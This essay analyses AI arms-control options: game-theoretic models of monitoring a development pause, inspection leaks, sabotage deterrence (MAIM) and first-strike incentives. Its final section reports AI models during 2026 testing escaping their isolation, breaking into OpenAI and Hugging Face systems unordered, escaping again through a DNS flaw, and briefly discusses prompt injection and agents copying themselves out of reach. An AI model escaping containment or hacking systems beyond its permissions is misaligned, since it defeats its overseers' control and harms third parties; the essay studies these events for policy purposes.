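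The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it but ran a weapons programme that stayed secret until defectors revealed it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections of any member at short notice, yet Syria used chemical weapons after joining, and the other members responded by suspending some of its rights. Verification does little to deter violations if the penalty is small.

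*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (Baker, 2023) concludes from the nuclear record that the foreseeable problems of checking AI development could become no worse than those inspectors have already managed. This would take substantial preparation. Governments would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and they would need to set up an incomplete inspection system early, with the authority to close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. The conclusion applies to AI that needs thousands of specialised chips, and would be weaker if dangerous systems came to need far fewer.

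### How much monitoring deters a breakout

No inspection system would catch every violation, so governments have to decide how much detection is enough. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates this for a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The payoffs to each country are:

| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and its rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
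| Both keep to the pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

In Gan's model, two countries deciding whether to pause or race face a prisoner's dilemma. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full strategic control is worth 4, which they share equally unless one breaks out. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country.

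If monitors catch a breakout in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. Let p be the chance of that. A country that breaks out can expect

1.0p + 3.2(1 − p).

Cheating gets a country no more than the 2.5 it gets by complying when p, the probability of detection, is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. The threat to resume racing is credible because the cheated country gets 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by waiting.

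The next step is to turn that probability into a rate. Gan assumes that monitors find an ongoing breakout at random, at an average rate of m times a month. The chance that they find it within a response window of w months is

1 − e^(−mw).

Setting this equal to 32% gives m = 0.383/w. For a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032. Monitors would then take 31 months on average to find a breakout, but the chance of finding it early is enough to make cheating unattractive.

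The monitoring rate must also be low enough that both countries still prefer the agreement to a race. Monitoring at rate m lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Before monitoring is counted, a mutual pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.056. At the start of the pause, then, any rate between 0.032 and 0.056 works. At 0.032, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 0.86, to 1.64, which is still more than the 1.0 it would get from racing.

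### Why time runs out

Gan defines the follower's response window as the time the follower would need to catch up with the paused leader. If the leader can respond instantly, it can wait to act until just before the follower catches up. At the start, catching up takes 12 months, twice the follower's lag. The follower gets 81% of its early progress from learning what the leader already knows, and it has less left to learn as the gap closes.

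Both countries stop improving their AI during the pause, but they keep building data centres. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, but research speeds up only with the square root of compute, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that breaks out after a year has the same distance to cover as it did at the start of the pause, but twice the research capacity. It catches up sooner, so monitors have to watch more closely to deter it.

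| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings a month needed to deter it | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The required rate rises to the highest rate the countries will pay for when the window shrinks to 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length at month 18.9. After two years, monitors could still deter a breakout, but paying for them would leave each country with a payoff of 0.70, less than it would get from a race.

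An outsider comparing the two countries' best models would see none of this, because the gap between them stays the same throughout the pause. If negotiators set a fixed standard at the start, such as detection within ten months, it would be too slow after a year.

### What moves the date

Gan varies the assumptions one at a time. The table shows the last month in which both countries would still accept the agreement and keep to it.

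| Change | Last month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower learns less from the leader and does more of its own research | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and does all its own research | Never starts |
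| The countries are level, and a breakout needs 12 months' progress to be decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are level, and a breakout needs six months' progress to be decisive | Never starts |

Cheaper monitoring does the most to prolong the agreement. Halving its cost makes the agreement last almost to the end of the 36-month pause that Gan considers. A secret programme started after month 31.8 could not catch up before the scheduled restart. The pause in Plan A would last five years, so it would need cheap monitoring or some other way to delay the agreement's breakdown.

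Shared safety research makes the pause more valuable. Gan's simulations suggest that the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause falls by about a third if the follower does as much safety research as the leader. Applying that reduction to the 10% risk in the game raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. The gain is small, but it makes breakout less tempting and lets both countries spend more on monitors. Inspectors would have to check the safety research too, and the benefit disappears if this raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

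A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up faster. If it relies on its own research, it needs 4.4 months to catch up at the start of the pause, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement between the two could at least begin.

If the countries are level in capability too, neither has a lead that the other must first erase. Suppose that a breakout becomes decisive once it makes as much progress as a full-speed programme would have made in the first 12 months. With research capacity doubling every year, a programme that starts d months into the pause needs

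12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12))

months to do that. The answer is 12 months at the start, 7.0 after a year and 3.9 after two.

In the formula, the window shrinks because research capacity grows, so the parties could keep it constant by freezing their stock of compute, provided nobody found better research methods in secret. Some draft treaties include limits on chip production. Gan treats the growth of compute as given and doesn't calculate the cost of such a limit, but the limit would be expensive for companies that want more chips to serve their customers.

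### How far to trust the date

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring to illustrate the argument, so month 18.9 isn't a forecast. The result also depends on how dangerous a race is. In Gan's main scenario, a full-speed race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. When the game uses these risks, the leader would at first rather wait than race, so its threat to restart isn't believable. The agreement works only from month 6.1, when safety research has made a race less dangerous, to month 10.4. In a milder scenario, with a 28% chance of catastrophe, the pause is worth so much less that the agreement fails almost immediately.

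Even when monitoring deters cheating in this game, the chance of disaster can be high if a country cheats anyway. At the 32% threshold, an attempted breakout still succeeds 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take about 0.19 findings a month at the start of the pause. Monitoring would then lower each country's payoff by 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. A government that worries its rival might miscalculate, or might value victory more than assumed in the table, would want a much lower chance of a successful breakout than the countries in the example can achieve while still benefiting from the agreement.

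Even with enough monitoring, it is still an equilibrium for both countries to race, because neither gains by waiting if it expects the other to advance. Monitoring makes cooperation possible, but each government must also expect the other to cooperate, as in the stag hunt.

The game also assumes that monitors never raise a false alarm, but a mistaken finding could restart the race between two countries that had both complied. The game treats being overtaken as decisive, although in Gan's main scenario the leader would still reach the most advanced stage of AI first once its pause ended. A breakout is therefore worth attempting only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example because the follower could disable its rival's programme before losing the lead again.

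### Inspections can expose secrets

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reassure one side can also show it where the other is vulnerable. Daley (2026) applies their argument to AI in *Proving the Negative*. An inspector checking whether a training run stayed below a limit may also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its compute, which data centres do military work, and how a leading laboratory trains its models.

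How serious this is depends on the technology. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, stays in one place and has one purpose, so a satellite can count it without learning much else. A fermenter might be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector has to go inside to find out. Satellites can also count data centres, but an inspector has to go inside one to find out what it is being used for.

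In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban would have needed inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the Americans wanted seven. The two sides failed to agree on this and other points, and the treaty they signed later that year didn't ban underground tests.

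Gan's monitoring cost covers the resources that inspections use but not the secrets they reveal. The cost is 27 in the main example, and an agreement can't start if it is more than 47. The countries would therefore refuse to sign if they valued the secrets that inspectors might learn at three quarters or more of the cost of the inspections.

Engineers hope to avoid this problem with systems that report only whether a data centre complied. Daley thinks the parties should test how much such a system leaks, and let the inspected country check what inspectors collect and keep. But better AI makes it easier to draw conclusions from records that look harmless. A list of when chips were busy, combined with power use and job advertisements, might reveal a laboratory's schedule. A country that fears this will share less, which leaves its rival with more doubt and a reason to demand more access. In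 the one-shot race models, learning that a rival is close behind could also make the race more dangerous.

How much doubt to accept is then a political decision. In the test-ban debate, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Supporters replied that this would be hard to do without leaving other traces. A similar argument could arise over AI. A 32% chance of detection would be enough in Gan's game, but an American senator could accurately object that most breakouts would succeed.

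Daley considers a more modest agreement, in which both countries declare large training runs in advance and let monitors confirm the declarations. They could keep developing AI but would be less likely to surprise each other. This would suit both governments if they expected any lead to be temporary, but a leading country that expected to stay ahead would have little reason to warn its rival.

### Would China cheat while the United States complied?

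Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that a treaty would bind only one side, because American courts would make American companies obey it while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies didn't have to. They say China is behind in AI models and chips, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down while it secretly sped up. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's record on nuclear arms control. They would rather the United States deny China chips, software and expertise, and develop AI as fast as possible.

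American employees can take evidence of cheating to journalists, courts or Congress, whereas a Chinese whistleblower would face much greater danger. Whistleblowing is one of the few verification methods that are ready now, but it would probably work worst in China, the country American officials trust least. The United States might therefore need more inspectors and equipment in China than China would need in America. Gan's model leaves out this difference because it sets one rate of monitoring for both countries.

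But the Versailles example is about a different failure, since Dodge and Hochberg themselves say the other powers knew Germany was cheating and lacked the will to respond. In Gan's game, the United States responds to cheating by resuming its own programme, which requires no help from China or an international court. However, American leaders might argue for too long over ambiguous evidence, and each month of delay brings the end of the agreement forward by about four months.

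Dodge and Hochberg call meaningful verification "almost impossible" because the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign. This is a strong objection to rules about how people use AI, but a weaker one to a limit on training, which inspectors can check by monitoring chips, without judging what the model is for. Their own plan also depends on tracking chips. They describe smuggling and rented foreign servers as ways around the current export controls, and both would also be ways to evade a treaty. Evasion would do more harm under a treaty, however, because China would be advancing while the United States was not.

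Democratic governments have also abandoned their commitments. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran while inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. Chinese officials could cite this, and they would want assurance as well. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, describes three ways to provide it: human oversight, technical proofs, and checks built into infrastructure. According to the paper, these vary in maturity and need more testing. The collaboration suggests that experts on both sides can work on the problem together, but it doesn't show what either government would accept.

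Dodge and Hochberg expect China to join only if it thinks a treaty would give it an advantage over the United States. The countries in Gan's model are also motivated by a lower risk of catastrophe, which accounts for 0.9 of the 1.5 that each gains from a pause. This would motivate China only if its leaders believed in that risk. If they thought a race had a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe instead of 40%, they would gain only 0.9 from a pause by the same formulas. Deterring them on terms they would accept would then require a response window of about 17 months, but the window is only 12 months long on the first day.

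## Threats of sabotage and retaliation in place of an agreement

Governments that can't agree on a limit on AI, or can't check that it is being followed, might still restrain each other with threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that tries to dominate the others with AI should expect them to sabotage its project before it succeeds, which may deter it from trying. In an example from TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Beijing is on the verge of superintelligence, ahead of the American laboratories, so the United States threatens cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, whether or not China could control what it was building.

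The risk that a country loses control of its own AI gives rivals a second reason to intervene. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate by the think tank IAPS, points out that an American superintelligence that disempowered both the United States and China would be no better for China than American domination.

Sabotage could escalate from covert interference in a training run to missile strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to threaten sabotage without any agreement. They want governments to make these threats less dangerous by talking to each other, checking what data centres are used for, and building data centres far from cities so that an attack would not kill civilians.

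### What the threat needs

For a threat of sabotage to deter an AI project, a rival has to notice the project in time and be able to stop it. The government behind the project has to believe that the rival would stop it, and both sides have to understand what would provoke an attack. The attack also mustn't start a wider war.

The strongest part of the case for MAIM is the claim that states can stop a rival's project. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) notes that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. *Against racing to AGI* reports that in 2025 AI companies generally reached only level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where level five would keep out the best-resourced states.

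It is less clear that anyone would carry out the threat. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that it isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could mount the necessary attack without nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, and they expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

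Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little excuse to spy on rival laboratories and prepare attacks, since that is already their job. This is a good reason to expect preparations, but it is weaker evidence about whether a president would order an attack.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how that standoff developed. The United States spent the 1940s and 1950s trying to preserve its nuclear lead. As the lead shrank, states turned to forces that could survive a first attack and strike back. Neither side then had a reason to start a nuclear war, because neither could win one.

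Nuclear retaliation follows an attack, which is hard to miss. Under MAIM, a state would sabotage a rival's AI project before any attack, in response to research that may look like ordinary commercial work. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison leaves out much of the difficulty, because China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons it could respond with.

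In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that states could retaliate reliably or identify an attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage requires neither, because a spoiled training run sets a project back even if nobody knows who spoiled it. But an anonymous attack is a poor warning, because the victim may blame a software fault or may not know which of its actions provoked the attack.

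The penalty for defying MAIM is also much smaller than the penalty for starting a nuclear war, since a country may lose only its AI project rather than its cities. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a country loses about as much by giving up the project as by having a rival destroy it.

Their objection can be made exact. Let W be the value of a successful project, z the chance that rivals stop it, and k any further harm that the sabotage does. Leaving aside the cost of running the project, carrying on is worth

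(1 − z)W − zk

more than giving up. If k is zero, this is positive unless sabotage is certain to succeed, so the threat never persuades the country to stop, although the sabotage itself may stop it. If k is a quarter of W, the country gives up once z is above 80%.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even against a country that continued its project. Protecting the project would use up money and staff, and a threat aimed at the most dangerous methods might push the country towards safer ones. The payoffs in *Against racing to AGI* also suggest that the threat has some effect. The payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, because a lead is hard to keep, partly due to theft and sabotage. But a country still loses nothing by racing, since the payoff is 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. Restraint would become the better response to restraint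 only if the payoff for racing alone fell below 3.

### Root's models of mutual sabotage

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) builds a series of games between the United States and China. In the first, a single-round prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for both countries to adopt a policy of sabotage.

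Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. The last version adds the cumulative risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation, which could create the conditions for cooperation to stop the technology from spreading.

The next table uses illustrative payoffs, not Root's, to show how additions of this kind can change a game. Each row gives one country's payoffs.

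| Version | Neither sabotages | It sabotages alone | Its rival sabotages alone | Both sabotage | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth only | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| With decisive weapons | 4 | 8 | −2 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| With decisive weapons and a shared danger | 4 | 3 | −7 | −3 | Stag hunt |

In the second row, a country with an undamaged programme gains a military advantage worth 3 over a rival with a damaged one, and the rival loses 3. This raises the reward for sabotaging a peaceful rival from 1 to 4.

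Root's finding that repetition makes things worse is surprising, because repetition normally makes cooperation easier. Decisive weapons may partly explain this. By the grim trigger formula, cooperation can be sustained only if the next round counts at least one third as much as the present one in the first version, and at least two thirds as much in the second. Suppose that each round has a 40% chance of being the last because somebody gains a decisive advantage. The next round then counts at most 0.6 times as much as the present one, which is enough to sustain cooperation in the first version but not in the second. Repetition could even do harm if the damage carried over, because a country that sabotaged early would start every later round ahead.

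In the third row, both countries' payoffs fall by 5 if either uses sabotage, on the assumption that a hostile race, with secret and rushed projects, makes a catastrophe more likely. A country no longer gains by attacking a peaceful rival. But sabotage is still the best reply to sabotage, and a country does better to leave its rival alone only if it is more than 80% sure that the rival will do the same.

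### Unclear lines

Hendrycks and Khoja consider it worth deterring "intelligence recursion", their term for AI systems carrying out AI research and development with full autonomy. They agree that a threat to attack when a rival reaches "AGI" would be too vague.

Recursion is a clearer line than that, but a laboratory may approach it gradually. Rendall and colleagues write that early stages are arguably visible already, given how much AI coding agents contribute to AI engineering. A rival would have to judge from outside how much of the work people still did. David Abecassis, another critic, says recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years, and that inspections could help states enforce an earlier line if recursion turned out to be too late.

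They also argue that a line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have not said exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But a company could cross an AI line while trying to improve its products, whereas nobody takes down another country's power grid as part of ordinary business.

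### Hidden projects and false alarms

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies could easily watch the wrong things. Chips and data centres are the easiest to count, but a better algorithm could matter more. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised by what it had achieved with comparatively little computing infrastructure. Monitoring several laboratories, each with more than one site, would also strain any intelligence service.

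The opposite mistake is to see a threat where there is none. In Arnold's example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to attack, when China is only planning a national cloud computing service.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has a dangerous project under way. An intelligence service would detect such a project 90% of the time, but it would also raise the alarm 10% of the time when no project existed. The chance that an alarm is real is then

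0.045/(0.045 + 0.095),

or 32%. About two attacks in three would hit a harmless project if the government acted on every alarm.

Better spying would reduce these errors, but like inspections, it can expose secrets. The rival can't tell whether the spies want to check its progress or copy its methods, and it has good reason to spread false information.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but under a policy of sabotage, a government might respond to a false alarm by attacking rather than by speeding up its own programme.

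### The incentive to strike first

Arnold also describes a spiral in which each country fears that the other's fear will lead it to attack. If the United States thinks China is about to attack its AI projects, it may want to attack first, and Chinese officials can anticipate this.

Countries can end up attacking each other even if neither wants a conflict. Suppose that each gets a payoff of 4 if both wait. If only one strikes, it gets 3, because of the damage from retaliation, and its victim gets −2. If both strike, each gets 0. A country that is sure its rival will wait does better to wait too. But if the rival will strike with probability q, the expected payoff is 4 − 6q from waiting and 3 − 3q from striking, so a country does better to strike once q is above one third. Every false alarm, hostile speech or unexplained computer failure may push q toward that threshold.

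Secret cyberattacks add to the danger because both sides could expect to win a confrontation. Rendall and colleagues warn that a government might enter one without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems.

To slow the spiral, Hendrycks and Khoja recommend an escalation ladder, in which a state begins with a limited intervention, shows it is willing to go further, and gives its rival a chance to respond. They concede that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work. They argue that this danger comes from superintelligence itself, and that a ladder is better than unplanned attacks.

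### Why the threat may be temporary

A government can escalate gradually from covert sabotage to missile strikes only if the milder methods work. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that AI could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks much harder, because a well-funded project could use large numbers of AIs to find and fix its own security flaws. If those methods stopped working, missiles would be the only threat left. A government might then have to choose between doing nothing and bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country, perhaps on mistaken evidence.

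Missile strikes on large data centres might not work for long either. Better algorithms and chips, and methods for training one model across many sites, may eventually let developers move beyond the frontier without such data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect deterrence to slow AI progress for a while rather than stop it permanently.

Deterrence also works only if each government knows that the other regards some kinds of AI development as intolerable. Everyone with the authority to start a project or order an attack has to know this too. A long standoff could encourage governments to build AI systems for use against their rivals, and to train those systems to seek power. But the delay would also give researchers more time to make AI safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say which effect is larger, or whether deterrence or a race carries the greater risk of nuclear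 war.

Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect MAIM to last indefinitely, but they want it to hold for some years, until governments can move to a more stable system with better verification. Its value therefore depends heavily on whether governments use that time to prepare such a system.

### Does fear of losing outweigh the shared danger?

As mentioned earlier, a shared catastrophe has no effect on the decision to move first in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. The payoffs show why. A country pays a cost I to deploy AGI first. With probability π the AI is safe and brings that country a benefit V. Otherwise both countries lose D. If the winner takes everything, the country that goes first expects

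πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the country that waits expects

−(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. Going first is better whenever V is greater than I/π.

In a nuclear standoff, the country that waits loses nothing, because no war begins unless somebody starts one. A first strike is then worthwhile only if V is greater than

[I + (1 − π)D]/π.

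With I = 1, π = 0.5 and D = 10, the threshold is 2 in the AI race and 12 in the nuclear standoff. Increasing D to 100 raises the nuclear threshold to 102 but leaves the AI threshold at 2.

In the AI race, a country gains on balance from deploying only if V is above 12. When V is between 2 and 12, it deploys at an expected loss because it expects to lose more by coming second. The paper calls this range the "suicide region". An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, concludes that governments should give up the "comforting delusion that deterrence will save us".

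The prospect of a larger catastrophe can even encourage a country to hurry. If it thinks its own AI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has 50%, going first reduces its expected loss by 10% of D, the loss from a catastrophe. If D is 10, the reduction is 1, which equals the cost of deploying. Any benefit then makes it worthwhile to go first, and two countries could each believe that their own AI was safer.

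Adding sabotage to the model gives a more hopeful result than the article suggests. If rivals stop any project with probability z, going first is better only when V is greater than I/[(1 − z)π]. At z = 90%, the threshold rises from 2 to 20, and the suicide region moves from 2–12 to 20–30. A country that expected an enormous benefit would still take the risk.

An agreement to share the benefits could eliminate the region. With the original numbers, this happens when the country that comes second receives about 45% of V. Neither country would rely on a promise to hand over that much after the race, so the agreement would need its own means of enforcement.

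### Sabotage compared with resuming development

In Gan's model, the threat is milder. If one country breaks a pause, the other resumes its own programme. The table compares the three kinds of threat.

| | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage | Resuming development |
|---|---|---|---|
| What provokes it | A nuclear attack | A project that could bring dominance | A breach of an agreed pause |
| What it does | Destroys the attacker | Stops or delays the project | Restores the competition |
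| Who can threaten it | States whose nuclear forces can survive an attack | States that can reach the project | States that can still catch up |
| Result of a false alarm | Possible nuclear war | An attack on a harmless project | A race that neither side wanted |

A threat to resume AI development is usually easier to believe than a threat of sabotage. A government can resume development on its own territory without attacking anyone, and it has good reason to do so if it expects to do better by racing than by waiting. A government that threatens sabotage may later decide that a wider war would be worse than letting the rival project continue.

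Sabotage can work for a country that is too far behind to catch up, and it removes a dangerous project, whereas resuming development adds a second one. A government could therefore plan to resume its own development if it discovered a breach early and to use sabotage if it discovered one late. But after a late discovery, it would have the least time to check the evidence, and its rival would be most determined to protect the project.

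### When threats support a treaty

A threat replaces a treaty when each government decides for itself what the limit is, whether its rival has crossed it, and how to respond, but supports one when the parties have settled those questions in advance. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for a moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country that had not signed. Such an attack would still be extremely dangerous, but the limit would be public, and several governments could examine the evidence before anyone acted.

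Hendrycks and Khoja hope that threats will lead to agreements of this kind. States have little reason to accept inspections now, but might accept them if the alternative were constant espionage and a risk of attack. Nuclear history gives this hope some support. Fujimoto and Benz describe how the superpowers turned to arms control after new weapons and defences made deterrence unstable. One result was the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences because a country that could shoot down its rival's missiles would have less to fear from retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly ask states not to protect AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation.

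Threats can also make a treaty harder to reach, because they make verification harder. An attacker could choose targets from the same list of data centres that lets inspectors count chips. A country that expects sabotage therefore has a reason to hide its chips, spread them over many sites and keep inspectors out.

The kill switches in Plan A would avoid this problem, because both governments would agree to the sabotage beforehand and neither would need to break into a secret project. But each government would have to let its rival hold the switch, which requires much more cooperation than MAIM does.

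## Do models of rival states fit AI systems that act on their own?

Every promise and threat discussed so far assumes that a government gives an order and its machines carry it out. But AI systems can also act without orders. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, with some of their safeguards turned down, when the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, Beijing might reasonably have taken this for an American attack.

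Models of rival states usually assume that the players stay the same and that each controls its own moves. They also assume that the other side can see those moves and has time to respond, that training compute is a fair measure of capability, and that each player knows what the others want. AI agents make all of these assumptions less reliable, but in some cases changing a number in the model is enough to fix the problem.

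### The case for a new game theory

OODA Loop's *The AI Agent Era Requires a New Kind of Game Theory* introduces a 2025 WIRED interview with Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who sits on OpenAI's board. Kolter thinks agents may pose unique challenges, especially when they start talking to one another. His research group has found many ways to trick AI models into misbehaving. Such tricks matter for game theory because they may let one player choose another's move. A message in an ordinary game only gives a player information, but a message to an AI agent can also contain hidden instructions that the agent follows, which is called prompt injection.

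In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) also think that AI agents differ from the players game theorists usually study. They want to extend game theory to highly advanced agents, and they expect the differences to create opportunities for cooperation as well as problems.

Vincent Boulanin and colleagues at SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies peace and security, worry that AI agents could each do what their owners intended and still cause harm together. In one of their examples, two states use AI agents for cyber defence and attack. The attacking agent learns that bolder attacks get it further into a network, the defending agent learns that hitting back works better than waiting, and the two states end up in a conflict that neither planned. The "flash crash" of 2010 is a precedent. Trading algorithms reacting to one another helped cause a 15-minute collapse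 of the American stock market that cost about $1 trillion.

Boulanin and colleagues point out that no framework requires laboratories to test their agents against other laboratories' agents. They propose neutral test environments and a "social contract" of behavioural norms for agents. In 2025, the year before the break-in at Hugging Face, their essay described agents as limited to fairly simple tasks, such as booking flights.

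In *AI as Strategist* (2026), RAND researcher Michael Mazarr imagines governments letting AI models run their foreign strategy, mostly against other governments' models. He gave strategy scenarios to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and had them react to one another's moves. The exercises suggested that agents would trade dozens of moves a day, probing for advantage, and slide towards conflict even when aware of the danger of escalation. Leaders might become onlookers, afraid to take back control.

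Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal, because it comes from a few models and scenarios, and doubts that leaders would ever hand strategy over to AI completely. Controlled experiments are a better guide to how agents behave. But agents could cause problems for a treaty long before they make foreign policy, as the incidents of 2026 show.

### Who the players are

Most of the models described earlier have the same two governments as players throughout. AI agents are harder to count. Mazarr recounts that when Moltbook, an internet forum meant only for AI agents, opened in January 2026, some of its users turned out to be people pretending to be agents. A developer can also copy an agent millions of times. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that copies are best treated as one decision-maker if they share goals and can coordinate. If they can't coordinate, a single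 company may be running a very large number of players.

Models of who joins a treaty, such as Barrett's, arguably need little change, because governments and companies still sign agreements, admit inspectors and pay penalties. A court can fine OpenAI, but fining one of its AI agents would be pointless. OpenAI also acted as a single party throughout 2026. It paused training, restarted it, and on 30 November proposed shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*.

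This reply works for any agent that somebody owns and can switch off. If an agent copied itself to computers that its developer couldn't reach, no signatory could answer for its conduct, and inspectors wouldn't find it by checking the developer's data centres. The agent would then be an additional player in the game, one that hadn't signed the treaty.

### Moves that nobody ordered

The Hugging Face incident was one of several. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes recent cyber incidents reported by every major AI laboratory. Anthropic's models got into systems without authorisation during testing, after someone mistakenly gave them internet access. A Meta model hacked an outside system because a testing company had misconfigured its equipment, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

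In July OpenAI also paused internal access to a model it had trained for long-running tasks. The model had failed in new ways the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that such a model's persistence lets it solve hard problems but also gives it more chances to do something unwanted.

OpenAI strengthened its security after the Hugging Face incident, but models got out again in September (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). This time they used a flaw in DNS, the system that translates web addresses, to reach outside services. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

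Economists handle this kind of problem with models of delegation, in which a principal gives orders to an agent that may not follow them. In a simple version, two governments have a repeated agreement and both follow grim trigger. Each side's AI always obeys an order to defect, but when ordered to cooperate, it defects with probability ε in each round. Neither government can tell whether the other side's defection was ordered.

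With the earlier payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, subtract 1 from everything so that a collapsed agreement is worth nothing. Ordering cooperation is then worth

[2(1 − ε)² + 3ε(1 − ε)] / [1 − w(1 − ε)²],

and ordering defection is worth 4(1 − ε). Cooperation is at least as good when

w ≥ (2 − ε) / [4(1 − ε)²].

| Chance that an AI strays in a round | Weight on the future needed (w) | Average round of the first stray move |
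|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | Never |
| 1% | 0.51 | 50 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 5 |
| 20% | 0.70 | 3 |
| 30% | 0.87 | 2 |

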